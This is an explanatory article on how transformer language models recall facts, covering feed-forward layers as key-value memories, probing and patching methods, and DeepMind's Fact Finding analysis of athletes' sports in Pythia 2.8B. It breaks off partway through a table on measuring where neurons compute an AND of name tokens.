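# Factual recall and memorisation in transformer feed-forward layers

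## What happens when a transformer recalls a fact?

Factual recall is when a language model produces a fact that the prompt does not contain. Given the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model of even moderate size will usually continue with "basketball". The prompt doesn't mention basketball, so the association has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every prompt. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a neural network computes from its weights and intermediate values. Researchers can say roughly where in the network the association enters, and they can read it from the internal vectors once it is there. They don't yet know how the weights produce the sport from the name, and this step may have very little structure for a person to find.

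### From text to a score for "basketball"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Michael" and "Jordan" are typically one token each, but GPT-2 splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". An embedding matrix then assigns each token a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

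That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP. Both add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing:

x_new = x_old + a + m

In this equation, a is the summed output of the attention heads and m is the output of the feed-forward layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds remains available until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

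Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a linear function of the vectors at those positions. Separate matrices determine where a head takes information from and what information it takes. In the Jordan prompt, a head at the "Jordan" position can bring over a vector that marks the preceding token as "Michael". Because no position in these models receives information from later ones, "Jordan" is the first position where both halves of the name are available.

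After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position, the word "of", by an unembedding matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each candidate next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. The stream is a sum, and each logit is linear in it apart from a rescaling step that most analyses leave aside. A researcher can therefore split the score for "basketball" into the amounts that individual heads and feed-forward layers contributed.

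### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The feed-forward layer processes one position at a time. It computes

m = W_out · f(W_in x)

where x is the vector from the residual stream, W_in is a matrix that typically expands x to four times its length, f is a non-linear function applied to each resulting number separately, and W_out is a matrix that brings the result back to the original length. Each of the numbers in the middle belongs to one neuron. In the standard design these layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, which is one reason to suspect that the facts are in them.

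A rearrangement of the formula makes the suspicion more concrete. Write kᵢ for row i of W_in and vᵢ for column i of W_out. Multiplying x by W_in gives one dot product per neuron, kᵢ · x, which is large when x has a large component in the direction of kᵢ. The function f turns that into an activation, hᵢ = f(kᵢ · x). With the simplest common choice of f, called ReLU, positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. Multiplying by W_out then scales each column by its neuron's activation and adds up the results:

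m = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

The derivation is exact except that it leaves out constant bias terms. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, which the layer compares with the stream, and a vector of output weights, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the match. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called the input weights a key and the output weights a value. Others had already noticed the resemblance to an older design called a neural memory, which differs only in that it normalises the match scores to sum to one. Geva and colleagues then examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain, and the idea that a feed-forward layer looks up facts starts from that work.

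In the ideal case, the lookup would be one term of this sum. In an example from Beckmann (2026), *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, W_in detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, f suppresses stray partial matches, and W_out adds vectors for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Beckmann presents this as an idealisation and notes that one can read any matrix multiplication either as detecting patterns or as retrieving stored vectors, since the arithmetic is the same. The key-value form holds for every feed-forward layer, including one with random weights, so it takes experiments to show that a trained layer works as a memory in more than this formal sense.

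Geva and colleagues ran their experiments on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features (one in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes"), while those in the upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows. The researchers also multiplied each value by the output embedding, as though it were the final vector in the residual stream, and noted the highest-scoring token. In the upper layers, that token matched the next word of the text that most activated the corresponding key for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with about 0.0004% expected by chance. In layers 1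 to 10, the rate was close to zero.

So some neurons do work like small entries in a table, but the same experiments suggest that a layer's output is mostly a blend of many entries. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of the examples, the token that the whole layer ranked highest was not the top token of any of its 4,096 values. When a value did have the same top token as the layer, that token was a common word like "the" or "of" in 60% of cases.

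### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers use a few methods to find out which of these components matter for a given fact, and the methods do not all measure the same thing.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that tests whether a property can be read from an internal vector. For the Jordan prompt, one would collect the vectors at the last token of many athletes' names at one layer, fit one direction per sport so that the right sport gets the highest dot product, and test the result on athletes left out of the fitting. If the probe succeeds, the sport is linearly readable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers, which measure temperature without showing what the heat is used for.

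Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and checks what the model can no longer do. The choice of replacement matters somewhat, because the rest of the network may never have received a zero there in training. In that case, part of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. In a common version, which Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, apply to 17 models, a clean run gives the right answer, and a corrupted run loses it because the researchers have added noise to the embeddings of the name. They then repeat the corrupted run with one internal value restored from the clean run. The indirect effect of that value is

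P(right answer, restored run) − P(right answer, corrupted run)

A large patching effect means that restoring a component's value is enough to recover the answer. Ablation tests whether the model can produce the answer without that component. When a network has several routes to the same answer, patching a component can easily restore the answer even though ablating it doesn't remove the answer.

### Gathering, enriching and extracting

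*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the account of recall that most later work starts from. It examines GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, using about 1,200 factual prompts per model, all of which that model already completed correctly.

In outline, early attention heads first gather the tokens of the name on its last token. Feed-forward layers then enrich that position with attributes of the person or thing named. Later, attention heads carry the requested attribute to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the next word. (Geva and colleagues draw the lines slightly differently. They treat the gathering as part of the enrichment, and count the arrival of the relation, "plays the sport of", at the last position as a step of its own.)

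To test for enrichment, the researchers took the vector at the last token of the subject's name, converted it to scores over the vocabulary, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of matching tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the name's raw token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the separate token embeddings did not contain most of the attributes. Setting ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 to zero at that position reduced the share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

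In the lookup step, early layers build a vector for a name of several tokens, from which a linear probe can read the known attributes. This vector can be called a multi-token embedding. The "Jordan" position cannot receive information from the later words "plays the sport of", so the early layers retrieve facts about Michael Jordan regardless of which attribute the rest of the prompt will require.

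The model selects the answer later. Blocking the last position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut that probability by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. When this happened, the answer's average rank in the vector at the name was about 1,000, so the attention heads were selecting it over many higher-ranked tokens. Giving the heads vectors from the start of the enrichment reduced the rate at which they extracted the answer by up to half.

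Later work suggests that the extraction stage is more complicated. In its account of additive mechanisms, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads" that attend to the relation and hardly at all to the subject.

With a prompt about sports, such heads raise the scores of many sports at once, whoever the athlete is. When the researchers patched the top few of these heads with values from other subjects, performance did not fall on average. This helps explain why wrong answers of the right type rank just below the correct one. "Basketball" gets the highest score for Jordan because the heads that raise sports in general and the heads that raise answers linked to Jordan both add to its score.

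It is less clear how far this picture extends beyond GPT-style models. Choe and colleagues found the familiar reliance on early feed-forward layers in GPT models and most LLaMA models. In the Qwen family, early attention also mattered a great deal, and they conclude that it mattered more than the feed-forward layers for the models in their main comparison. However, their tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting the feed-forward layers with the most concentrated effect removed 84% of that effect, while cutting the corresponding attention layers removed 8%. They attribute this to information bypassing a blocked attention layer, which is plausible, but it seems safer to conclude that both contribute, as they report for the Qwen family as a whole.

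*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the first attention layer alone gave a recovery score of 0.238, restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 alone gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. No single feed-forward layer had an effect above about 0.03. These results fit gathering followed by enrichment, with the enrichment spread over several layers.

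### Why a name needs an AND

After attention has gathered the tokens, the stream at the last token of "Adam Smith" holds roughly a vector for "first name Adam" plus a vector for "surname Smith". This is not enough to identify the economist, because Adam Driver has the same first name and Will Smith has the same surname. The model needs something that responds to "Adam" and "Smith" together but not to either alone.

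Addition cannot supply this. Suppose that a linear readout gives each first name and each surname a score and adds the two. Then, whatever the scores are,

score(Adam Smith) + score(Will Driver) = score(Adam Driver) + score(Will Smith)

because both sides contain the same four terms. With a single economist to pick out, a well-placed threshold would still do. But no choice of scores can put both names on the left above a threshold and both names on the right below it, and a model that covers many thousands of people who share first names and surnames will run into conflicts of this sort constantly.

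The non-linear function f removes the obstacle. Suppose a neuron's key is the sum of the "Michael" and "Jordan" directions, with a constant of −1, and each direction contributes 1 when its token is present. For Michael Jordan, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the neuron fires. For Michael Smith or Keith Jordan, it is 1 − 1 = 0, so ReLU outputs 0. If the neuron's value is the "plays basketball" direction, this one neuron is enough to look up the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. A feed-forward layer can therefore store facts in this way, but the example doesn't show whether trained models do.

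### Why one neuron per fact is unlikely

Using a separate neuron for every name would be wasteful. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, each name could instead use a random set of ten. There are more than 10²³ such sets, and two names would share an average of 0.1 neurons. The contributions from Michael Jordan's ten neurons add up, and the occasional overlap with another name does little harm because a given position rarely holds more than one name. With 10,000 names in the layer, each neuron would be used for about a hundred of them.

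This is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so each neuron serves many features. The residual stream is also short of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, it carries the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. A researcher can therefore learn little from one neuron's weights alone. A neuron that fires on "Michael Jordan" might also fire on ninety-nine other people, and its value vector would then be a compromise among all their attributes.

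Beckmann argues that superposition leaves the mechanism intact, because a weight matrix maps directions to directions whether or not they line up with neurons. This is correct for W_out, but the AND happens at f, which acts on each neuron separately. If a "Michael Jordan" direction is spread over ten neurons, working out what f does to it requires tracking all ten, along with everything else that contributes to their inputs.

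Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models contain. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a vision-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its standard examples, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

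The disagreement about factual recall is narrower than it sounds, because a neuron can have a role without storing a fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect is easy to interpret, but it stores neither fact. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts.

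### The step that remains

Anyone with the weights can feed in "Michael Jordan", carry out every multiplication, and watch the basketball direction grow in the residual stream. But we lack an explanation of that arithmetic that a person could follow. It would cover which intermediate properties the early feed-forward layers compute from the two name tokens, how that computation is spread across neurons, and why these weights yield basketball for Michael Jordan and something else for another Michael. The most detailed attempt at such an explanation used athletes' sports as its test case.

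## Which parts of a real model look up an athlete's sport?

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, aimed to explain a factual lookup down to the level of neurons. The second post describes a preliminary step, removing everything from the model that the lookup doesn't need. This left five feed-forward layers that turn an athlete's name into a sport and are still right most of the time.

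The researchers wanted to understand one example in depth rather than facts in general. They chose athletes' sports because there are few possible answers and many athletes for each. Recognising an athlete also usually requires combining the tokens of a name, which they expected the model to do in superposition.

### 1,500 athletes and three sports

The experiments used Pythia 2.8B, an openly available GPT-style model with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. It was the smallest model that could name the right sport for a large number of athletes. Every prompt had two lines. The first was always "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and the second had the same form, but named a baseball, basketball or American football player and stopped before the sport. Without the example line, the model tended to give "his" or "her" a high probability as the next word. Golf isn't one of the three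 sports, so the example doesn't favour any of the answers.

The team started from several thousand athletes in Wikidata, a public database, and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The team acknowledges that this introduces some selection bias. If the model had learned nothing about a thousand of the athletes and guessed at random, it would get about 333 right, and a filter for correct answers would keep all 333. Requiring more than 50% removes many lucky guesses, but it can't remove confident ones. For example, the model may guess a sport from the cultural origin of a name, and the filter keeps only the athletes for whom that guess was right.

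The filter also guarantees that the full model scores 100%, so the accuracies below measure how much of the model's performance remains after each cut. Random guessing would score about a third.

### The head that reads the sport

The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. For each attention head and feed-forward layer at the last word of the prompt, they replaced its output with the one it produced for an athlete in a different sport. When they swapped in George Brett for Tim Duncan, for instance, they measured how far the score for "basketball" fell relative to "baseball". Only the final scoring step received the replacement, so no other component was affected and any change in the scores came directly from the component being tested.

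Few components had much effect. Several of those that did were attention heads, which attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name. Heads pass on information linearly, so if a head's output favours the right sport, the sport is linearly readable at the name.

The most important head was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16, counting from zero). At the last word, it brings the sport over from the name and adds to the score directly. At the name, it mostly attends to its own position and writes the sport there a second time. The next five most important heads get much of their signal from this copy. Some of those heads are selective. L19H24 is consistently important only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some baseball players. The team did not explain this selectivity.

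### A probe built from the model's own weights

When L16H20 attends entirely to the name, it adds W_OV x to the last position. Here x is the vector at the name, and W_OV is the fixed matrix that determines what the head passes on. If u_s is the unembedding row for a sport s, the head's contribution to that sport's score is u_s · W_OV x, leaving aside the rescaling step. The researchers turned this into a probe:

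score(s) = u_s · W_OV (x − x̄)

Subtracting x̄, the average of x over the athletes, sets the zero point. The probe computes this score for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" and picks the sport with the highest score. When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with the probe, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. Part of the drop is probably because the probe always uses the last token of the name, while the head sometimes attends to an earlier one. The researchers guess that four tokens of a five-token name can be enough to identify some athletes, in which case the lookup happens early.

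For much of the project, the team had used an ordinary trained probe, which also did well by layer 6. The probe built from the model's weights is better evidence. The residual stream in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to separate 1,500 athletes under practically any assignment of sports. A trained probe's accuracy on the athletes used to fit it is therefore not evidence that the model represents their sports. Testing on other athletes solves that problem, but, as with probes in general, the model might never use the information the probe finds.

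The weight-derived probe uses no data from the athletes except their average. Its directions are the ones along which L16H20 changes the scores of the three words, so when the probe works, it uses directions that the model itself relies on. All 1,500 athletes also remain available for later experiments. The team used the athletes to help choose the head, but picking one of about a thousand heads allows much less overfitting than adjusting 2,560 weights per sport. The team adds that trying every head and keeping the most accurate would be riskier than first narrowing the field by direct effect, as they did.

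### What the lookup can do without

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the same probe also works at earlier layers. Applying it after layer 6 amounts to replacing the outputs of layers 7 to 15 with their average. Accuracy was already about 90% after layer 6 and had largely levelled off by layer 8.

The researchers then removed the text before the name, including the example about golf, and gave the model only a beginning-of-text marker and the name. (They included the marker because models often give the first token of a text an abnormally large vector, which makes very short prompts hard to study.) Accuracy dropped only a little, so the model retrieves the sport when it processes the name, even when nothing before it suggests that sport will matter.

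Most of the attention could also be removed. From layer 2 onwards, replacing the attention output with its average did slight damage, but ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. The model evidently combines the tokens of the name in the first two layers, after which the feed-forward layers can do most of the lookup alone. Combining the tokens and looking up the sport still overlap somewhat, because the embedding of a surname often contains some information about the sport before any layer has processed it.

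Cutting feed-forward layer 1 also lowered accuracy only slightly. The table gives the accuracy after each cut, and each row includes all the cuts above it.

| Simplification | Probe after layer 6 | Probe after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe replaces all later layers | about 90% | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| Feed-forward layer 1 ablated | 81% | 90% |

Feed-forward layer 0 had to be kept, but a second embedding table could replace it without changing the model's output. This is because the attention heads and the feed-forward layer at each level of Pythia process the same input in parallel, so feed-forward layer 0 receives only the current token's embedding.

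For athletes with two-token names, the researchers also froze the attention weights in layers 0 and 1 at their averages, which cost little further accuracy. What enters layer 2 is then a plain sum:

x = F(first name) + L(surname) + b

L(surname) is the surname's embedding plus the output of feed-forward layer 0 for that token. F(first name) is computed from the first name's embedding and layer 0 output, after the attention heads' fixed matrices have transformed them. The term b is a constant. F and L map names to different parts of the space, so "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname. The researchers suspected that longer names would reduce to a similar sum but didn't check.

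This kind of input made it hard to tell Adam Smith from Adam Driver and Will Smith, so the feed-forward layers that follow must supply any information specific to the pair of names.

### The effective model

The reduced network, which the team calls the effective model, passes this sum through feed-forward layers 2 to 6 and applies a linear classifier to the result. Each of the five layers has about 10,000 neurons, so the model still uses about 50,000 neurons for only 1,500 facts. Nanda and colleagues count this mismatch as a weakness of their analysis. Many different accounts of what the neurons do could fit so few facts, so the data don't determine each neuron's role.

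The team chose to stop at layer 6 somewhat arbitrarily. They could have picked almost any layer from 4 to 15, because accuracy rose fairly continuously, with diminishing returns after about layer 5. They think the later feed-forward layers only boost a signal that is already there. Layers 8, 11 and 13 have a large effect on what L16H20 receives, although the sport is mostly readable before any of them. But the table doesn't fit this view perfectly. Scaling up all three sport scores would leave their order unchanged, yet accuracy rises from 85% to 94% when layers 7 to 15 are available, a net gain of about 135 athletes. Boosting may lift a weak signal above interference from other content in the vector, or some of the lookup may happen after layer 6.

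Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the circuit more harshly by rebuilding it, including L16H20 and the later heads, and overwriting every connection outside it. The circuit was far more accurate when they overwrote those connections with average values than with values from an athlete in another sport, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. This below-chance score makes sense because the overwritten connections all carry evidence for a wrong answer.

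Miller and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation, since the original team wanted to find where recall happens and never claimed to have the full circuit. That seems fair, and auto_circuit's *Sports players official*, the documentation of the rebuilt version, also describes the exact set of connections as somewhat ambiguous. Still, the connections outside the circuit evidently carry enough information about the sport to override the circuit's output. The effective model can look up most athletes' sports when the rest of the network is suppressed, but it may not be the only part that normally does so.

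### The multi-token embedding hypothesis

Based on these results and earlier work, the researchers proposed a more general idea, the multi-token embedding hypothesis. It holds that an important role of the first 10% to 20% of a model's layers is to pick out a meaningful unit from the last few tokens, such as a full name, and build a multi-token embedding for it. The unit can vary in length, from "Michael Jordan" in "the athlete Michael Jordan" to "Queen Elizabeth II" in "On her coronation, Queen Elizabeth II".

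The hypothesis likens the lookup to the ordinary embedding matrix, which has no internal steps to explain. It covers only the names of known people and things. No model could store a row for every pair of tokens, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs.

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) studied a related question, whether Pythia and Phi models can reproduce a whole name from the vector at its last token. They took this vector without the surrounding text and trained a single extra input vector to make the model write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The best rate for random sequences of three tokens was 9%, so the models treat names differently from arbitrary strings. How often a name occurs in ordinary training text affected how well the models reproduced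 it more than its number of tokens did.

But over a third of the names could not be recovered, and when one model could also consult the original text, its recovery rate rose from 64% to 93%. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token's vector doesn't in general hold the entire name. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a vector can carry "plays basketball" without carrying the spelling of "Jordan". It does suggest that the vector is not a complete record of the person, and that recovery fails more often for less common names. The sample of 1,500 athletes was unlikely to reveal this, because all of them had passed a test of confident recall.

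### Do early layers depend mainly on nearby tokens?

If early layers only built these vectors, their output at any token should depend almost entirely on the last few tokens. In the fifth post, the Google DeepMind team tested this stronger claim by running Pythia 2.8B on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and recording the residual stream at each layer. They then ran the model again on only the most recent tokens and compared the two vectors for the same token by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Before comparing, they subtracted the average vector over all tokens, since a large shared component would have made all the vectors look similar.

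With five tokens of context, the similarity was highest in the early layers, fell gradually between layers 0 and 10, and then roughly levelled off. When the researchers kept only the current token, similarity was much lower, even straight after layer 0, so nearby tokens matter from the beginning. This rules out the explanation that early similarity was high just because each vector starts as its own token's embedding and changes only slightly at each layer.

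Early layers aren't purely local, though. Even at layer 0, typical similarities were above 0.9 but often below 0.95. The two versions' shared portion of the vector's squared length is the square of their similarity, so a similarity of 0.9 leaves 19% unaccounted for. Truncation did much more damage to a long tail of tokens, many of which were commas, full stops, line breaks and common words such as "of" and "the". Other tokens made of letters, including fragments of longer words, had very high similarities. One possible explanation the team suggests is that the model can't do much with a word fragment until it has combined it with neighbouring tokens, whereas at a full stop it can start collecting information from further back immediately.

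The gradual fall also suggests that the strong claim about early layers in general is wrong, at least without qualification. If the truncated and full versions drift apart mainly between layers 0 and 10, much of the information from distant text enters in that range, which includes the layers that look up sports. The finding about athletes doesn't depend on the general claim, because the experiment with bare names had already shown that earlier text makes little difference to that lookup.

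Other measurements are also mixed. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found a similar tendency in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. A token's immediate neighbours contributed most in the first layers, and distant tokens contributed more in deeper layers. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compared the outputs of attention heads at different tokens and found that strong similarities in early layers occurred at almost random distances. But two tokens can have similar outputs without either influencing the other, so this is only weak evidence against local processing.

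### Beyond athletes and Pythia

Nanda and colleagues warn that they are extrapolating from a single kind of fact. They expect the same pattern wherever a model recognises a named thing and recalls its attributes, but say it may not hold when a question requires several steps of reasoning or the facts have a richer structure. Their method also suits simple cases best, because a three-way probe needs answers that fall into a few categories and, in this version, are single tokens.

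In the best replication, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) repeated the athlete analysis on three larger models. Probe accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, much as in Pythia. They then retrained only feed-forward layers in that range to give selected athletes a different sport. The new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than when they used other methods to choose which weights to retrain, which suggests that these layers supply the sport rather than merely contain it.

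Guo and colleagues found that, unlike in Pythia, some attention heads after layer 2 affect how readable the sport is. They suggest that these heads might still be gathering tokens, and they left the heads out of their edits, partly because earlier studies had pointed to feed-forward layers. The clean separation between gathering tokens and looking up the sport may therefore be particular to Pythia.

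Another limitation is that the experiments use a single prompt format. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that a model can use different circuits for different prompts within the same task, and that averaging over prompts hides this. Their result casts more doubt on the findings about L16H20 than on those about the lookup. Because "plays the sport of" comes after the name, rephrasing it can change how the model extracts the answer but not what the early layers have already retrieved. Different text before the name could affect the lookup, although the bare-name experiment suggests that the effect is usually small.

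It is also uncertain how many ways a model can retrieve the same fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that, for most of the facts it examined in newer Llama and Qwen models, more than one set of layers was sufficient to retrieve the fact. Evidence from several model families now supports the general claim that early feed-forward layers help build a readable vector for a familiar name. But the exact span of layers 2 to 6, and the finding that attention hardly matters after layer 1, are better treated as specific to Pythia 2.8B.

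## Do single neurons perform the lookup?

The effective model has five feed-forward layers and gives the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes with two-token names. Google DeepMind's team tried to work out what the neurons in those layers do in the third post of *Fact Finding*. They say they mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal, but they ruled out the simplest explanation of the lookup and the strong form of a more complicated one.

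### Two explanations of the same table

In both explanations, the five layers act as a table in which each entry is an AND of two tokens. The explanations differ on whether there is an intermediate step between the tokens and the sport.

Detokenisation means turning raw tokens into a representation of what they mean together. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Elhage and other researchers introduced the term in 2022 to describe how the first layers of a model they had trained map multi-token words to a "semantic representation". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that neurons that detokenise may also work as key-value stores. For example, a neuron that fires only when "Eiffel" and "Tower" are both present could add "is in Paris" in the same step.

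The first hypothesis, single-step detokenisation, applies this idea to neurons in superposition. Each neuron fires for a set of athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron assigned to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan computes roughly

(Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan)

and adds the facts about both players to the residual stream. This is noisy, because the neuron adds Duncan's facts when the name is Jordan's, and it also fires for "Tim Jordan". But Michael Jordan's other neurons are shared with different athletes. Only the facts about Jordan get support from all of them, and the errors tend to wash out.

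If this is right, the five layers work in parallel and a single layer could in theory replace them. A neuron that detects Michael Jordan should matter equally for every fact about him, from his sport to his shirt number. The neurons that pass the sport to L16H20, the attention head that extracts it, should also be the ones that compute the AND.

The second hypothesis, hash and lookup, is that the first few layers scramble the summed tokens into a code for the whole name, and later layers map that code to facts. The codes for any two names would be nearly orthogonal, even if the names shared a token. The term comes from computing, where a hash function turns an input into something that looks random, and a hash table uses the result to find stored data.

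Scrambling requires no knowledge of athletes, so a layer with random weights should do it reasonably well, and equally well for famous and invented names. The lookup layers hold all the knowledge and can use different neurons for different facts about the same person. For example, one neuron might fire for any basketball player, and another for anyone who plays for a team in Chicago. The hypothesis also weakly predicts a clean boundary between the scrambling layers and the lookup layers.

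The team deliberately stated both hypotheses in a strong form, so that experiments could contradict them, and didn't expect either to be exactly true.

### Why scrambling would help

Suppose a single neuron should fire for basketball players, and its input is the plain sum of the two name vectors. It effectively adds a first-name score to a surname score and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. This creates the same conflict as with Adam Smith and Will Driver. The swapped names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan use the same four scores as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, so a neuron that fires for both real players must also fire for at least one swapped name. For example, if Michael scores 3, Jordan 3, Tim 1 and Duncan 5, and the threshold is 5, both real players score 6. Tim Jordan scores 4, but Michael Duncan scores 8, so the neuron fires for that name too.

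A false alarm does no harm if nobody has the name, but some swapped names will belong to people who play something else.

Scrambled codes remove the constraint. Let c(name) be a code of length 1, and give the neuron the input weights

w = c(Michael Jordan) + c(Tim Duncan)

The dot product of w with either player's code is about 1. With Michael Duncan's code it is about 0, because that code is unrelated to the other two. A threshold of 0.5 now separates the two players from names like Michael Duncan.

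The codes can only be approximately orthogonal, which limits how many players one neuron can cover. Two random vectors of length 1 in Pythia's 2,560 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±0.02. If w is the sum of 500 codes, the 500 small errors for an unrelated name typically add up to about ±√500 × 0.02, or ±0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron would then be wrong for roughly one name in eight. It would still be a useful detector, and input weights fitted to the particular athletes could do better than a plain sum.

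This argument applies to one neuron that receives the raw sum, not to a whole layer, where many overlapping ANDs can add up to the right answer even though each sometimes misfires. Scrambling would therefore give a model a use for several layers in sequence, but we need experiments to find out whether Pythia's layers do any scrambling.

### Cutting the connections between layers

The team first tested whether the five layers work in parallel. For each pair of layers, they replaced what the later layer received from the earlier one with an average value. Later attention heads still received the earlier layer's real output, so any damage came from the broken connection between the two feed-forward layers.

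Performance dropped significantly, especially when the connection started at layer 2. The drop was clearer in loss and KL divergence (how far the predicted probabilities moved) than in accuracy. This is normal when many components contribute to one answer, because accuracy changes only when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.

Google DeepMind's team regard this as weak evidence against single-step detokenisation. Layer 2 might, for example, just double every surname's vector, and layer 3's weights might be adapted to the doubled vectors. Cutting the connection would then disrupt layer 3 even though layer 2 had computed nothing about the athlete. The damage therefore rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis. Finding no damage would have been strong evidence for single-step detokenisation.

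### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

The next experiment tested whether the same neurons supply every fact about a person. The researchers found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan:

- the sport he plays
- the state where he went to college
- the year of his NBA draft
- his team
- his league
- his shirt number
- the team he owned
- the film he starred in
- a year in which he played at the Olympics

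They then replaced each neuron's activation at the "Jordan" token with its average over all 1,500 athletes, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the log probability of each right answer changed. For every pair of facts, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of changes.

The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year (1984) and the Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. If the important neurons had recognised Michael Jordan and added everything known about him, removing one of them would have affected all nine answers similarly. Some neurons may still detect the name, but then each must supply only some of the facts.

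This result deserves limited weight, partly because it concerns only one very famous person. Later components may also compensate when a neuron is missing, which makes the effects of single neurons hard to interpret. Most of the roughly 50,000 neurons probably have tiny effects on any given fact, so noise could hide a relationship among the few that matter, although the team saw no relationship in scatter plots either.

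Low correlations fit the hash and lookup hypothesis well. Under this hypothesis, lookup neurons can be specific to one kind of fact, and changing one neuron in the scrambling layers would move the code in an arbitrary direction, which might raise the score of one right answer and lower that of another.

### Measuring where the AND is computed

The third test looks for the neurons that compute the AND, using a quantity the team calls the non-linear excess. Let A stand for "the first name is Michael" and B for "the surname is Jordan". For any number inside the model, such as a neuron's activation, the excess is

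E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(neither)

where E is the average over names of that kind. The table works this out for three simple units. The linear one adds 2 for Michael and 3 for Jordan.

| Unit | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
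| Linear | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0 |

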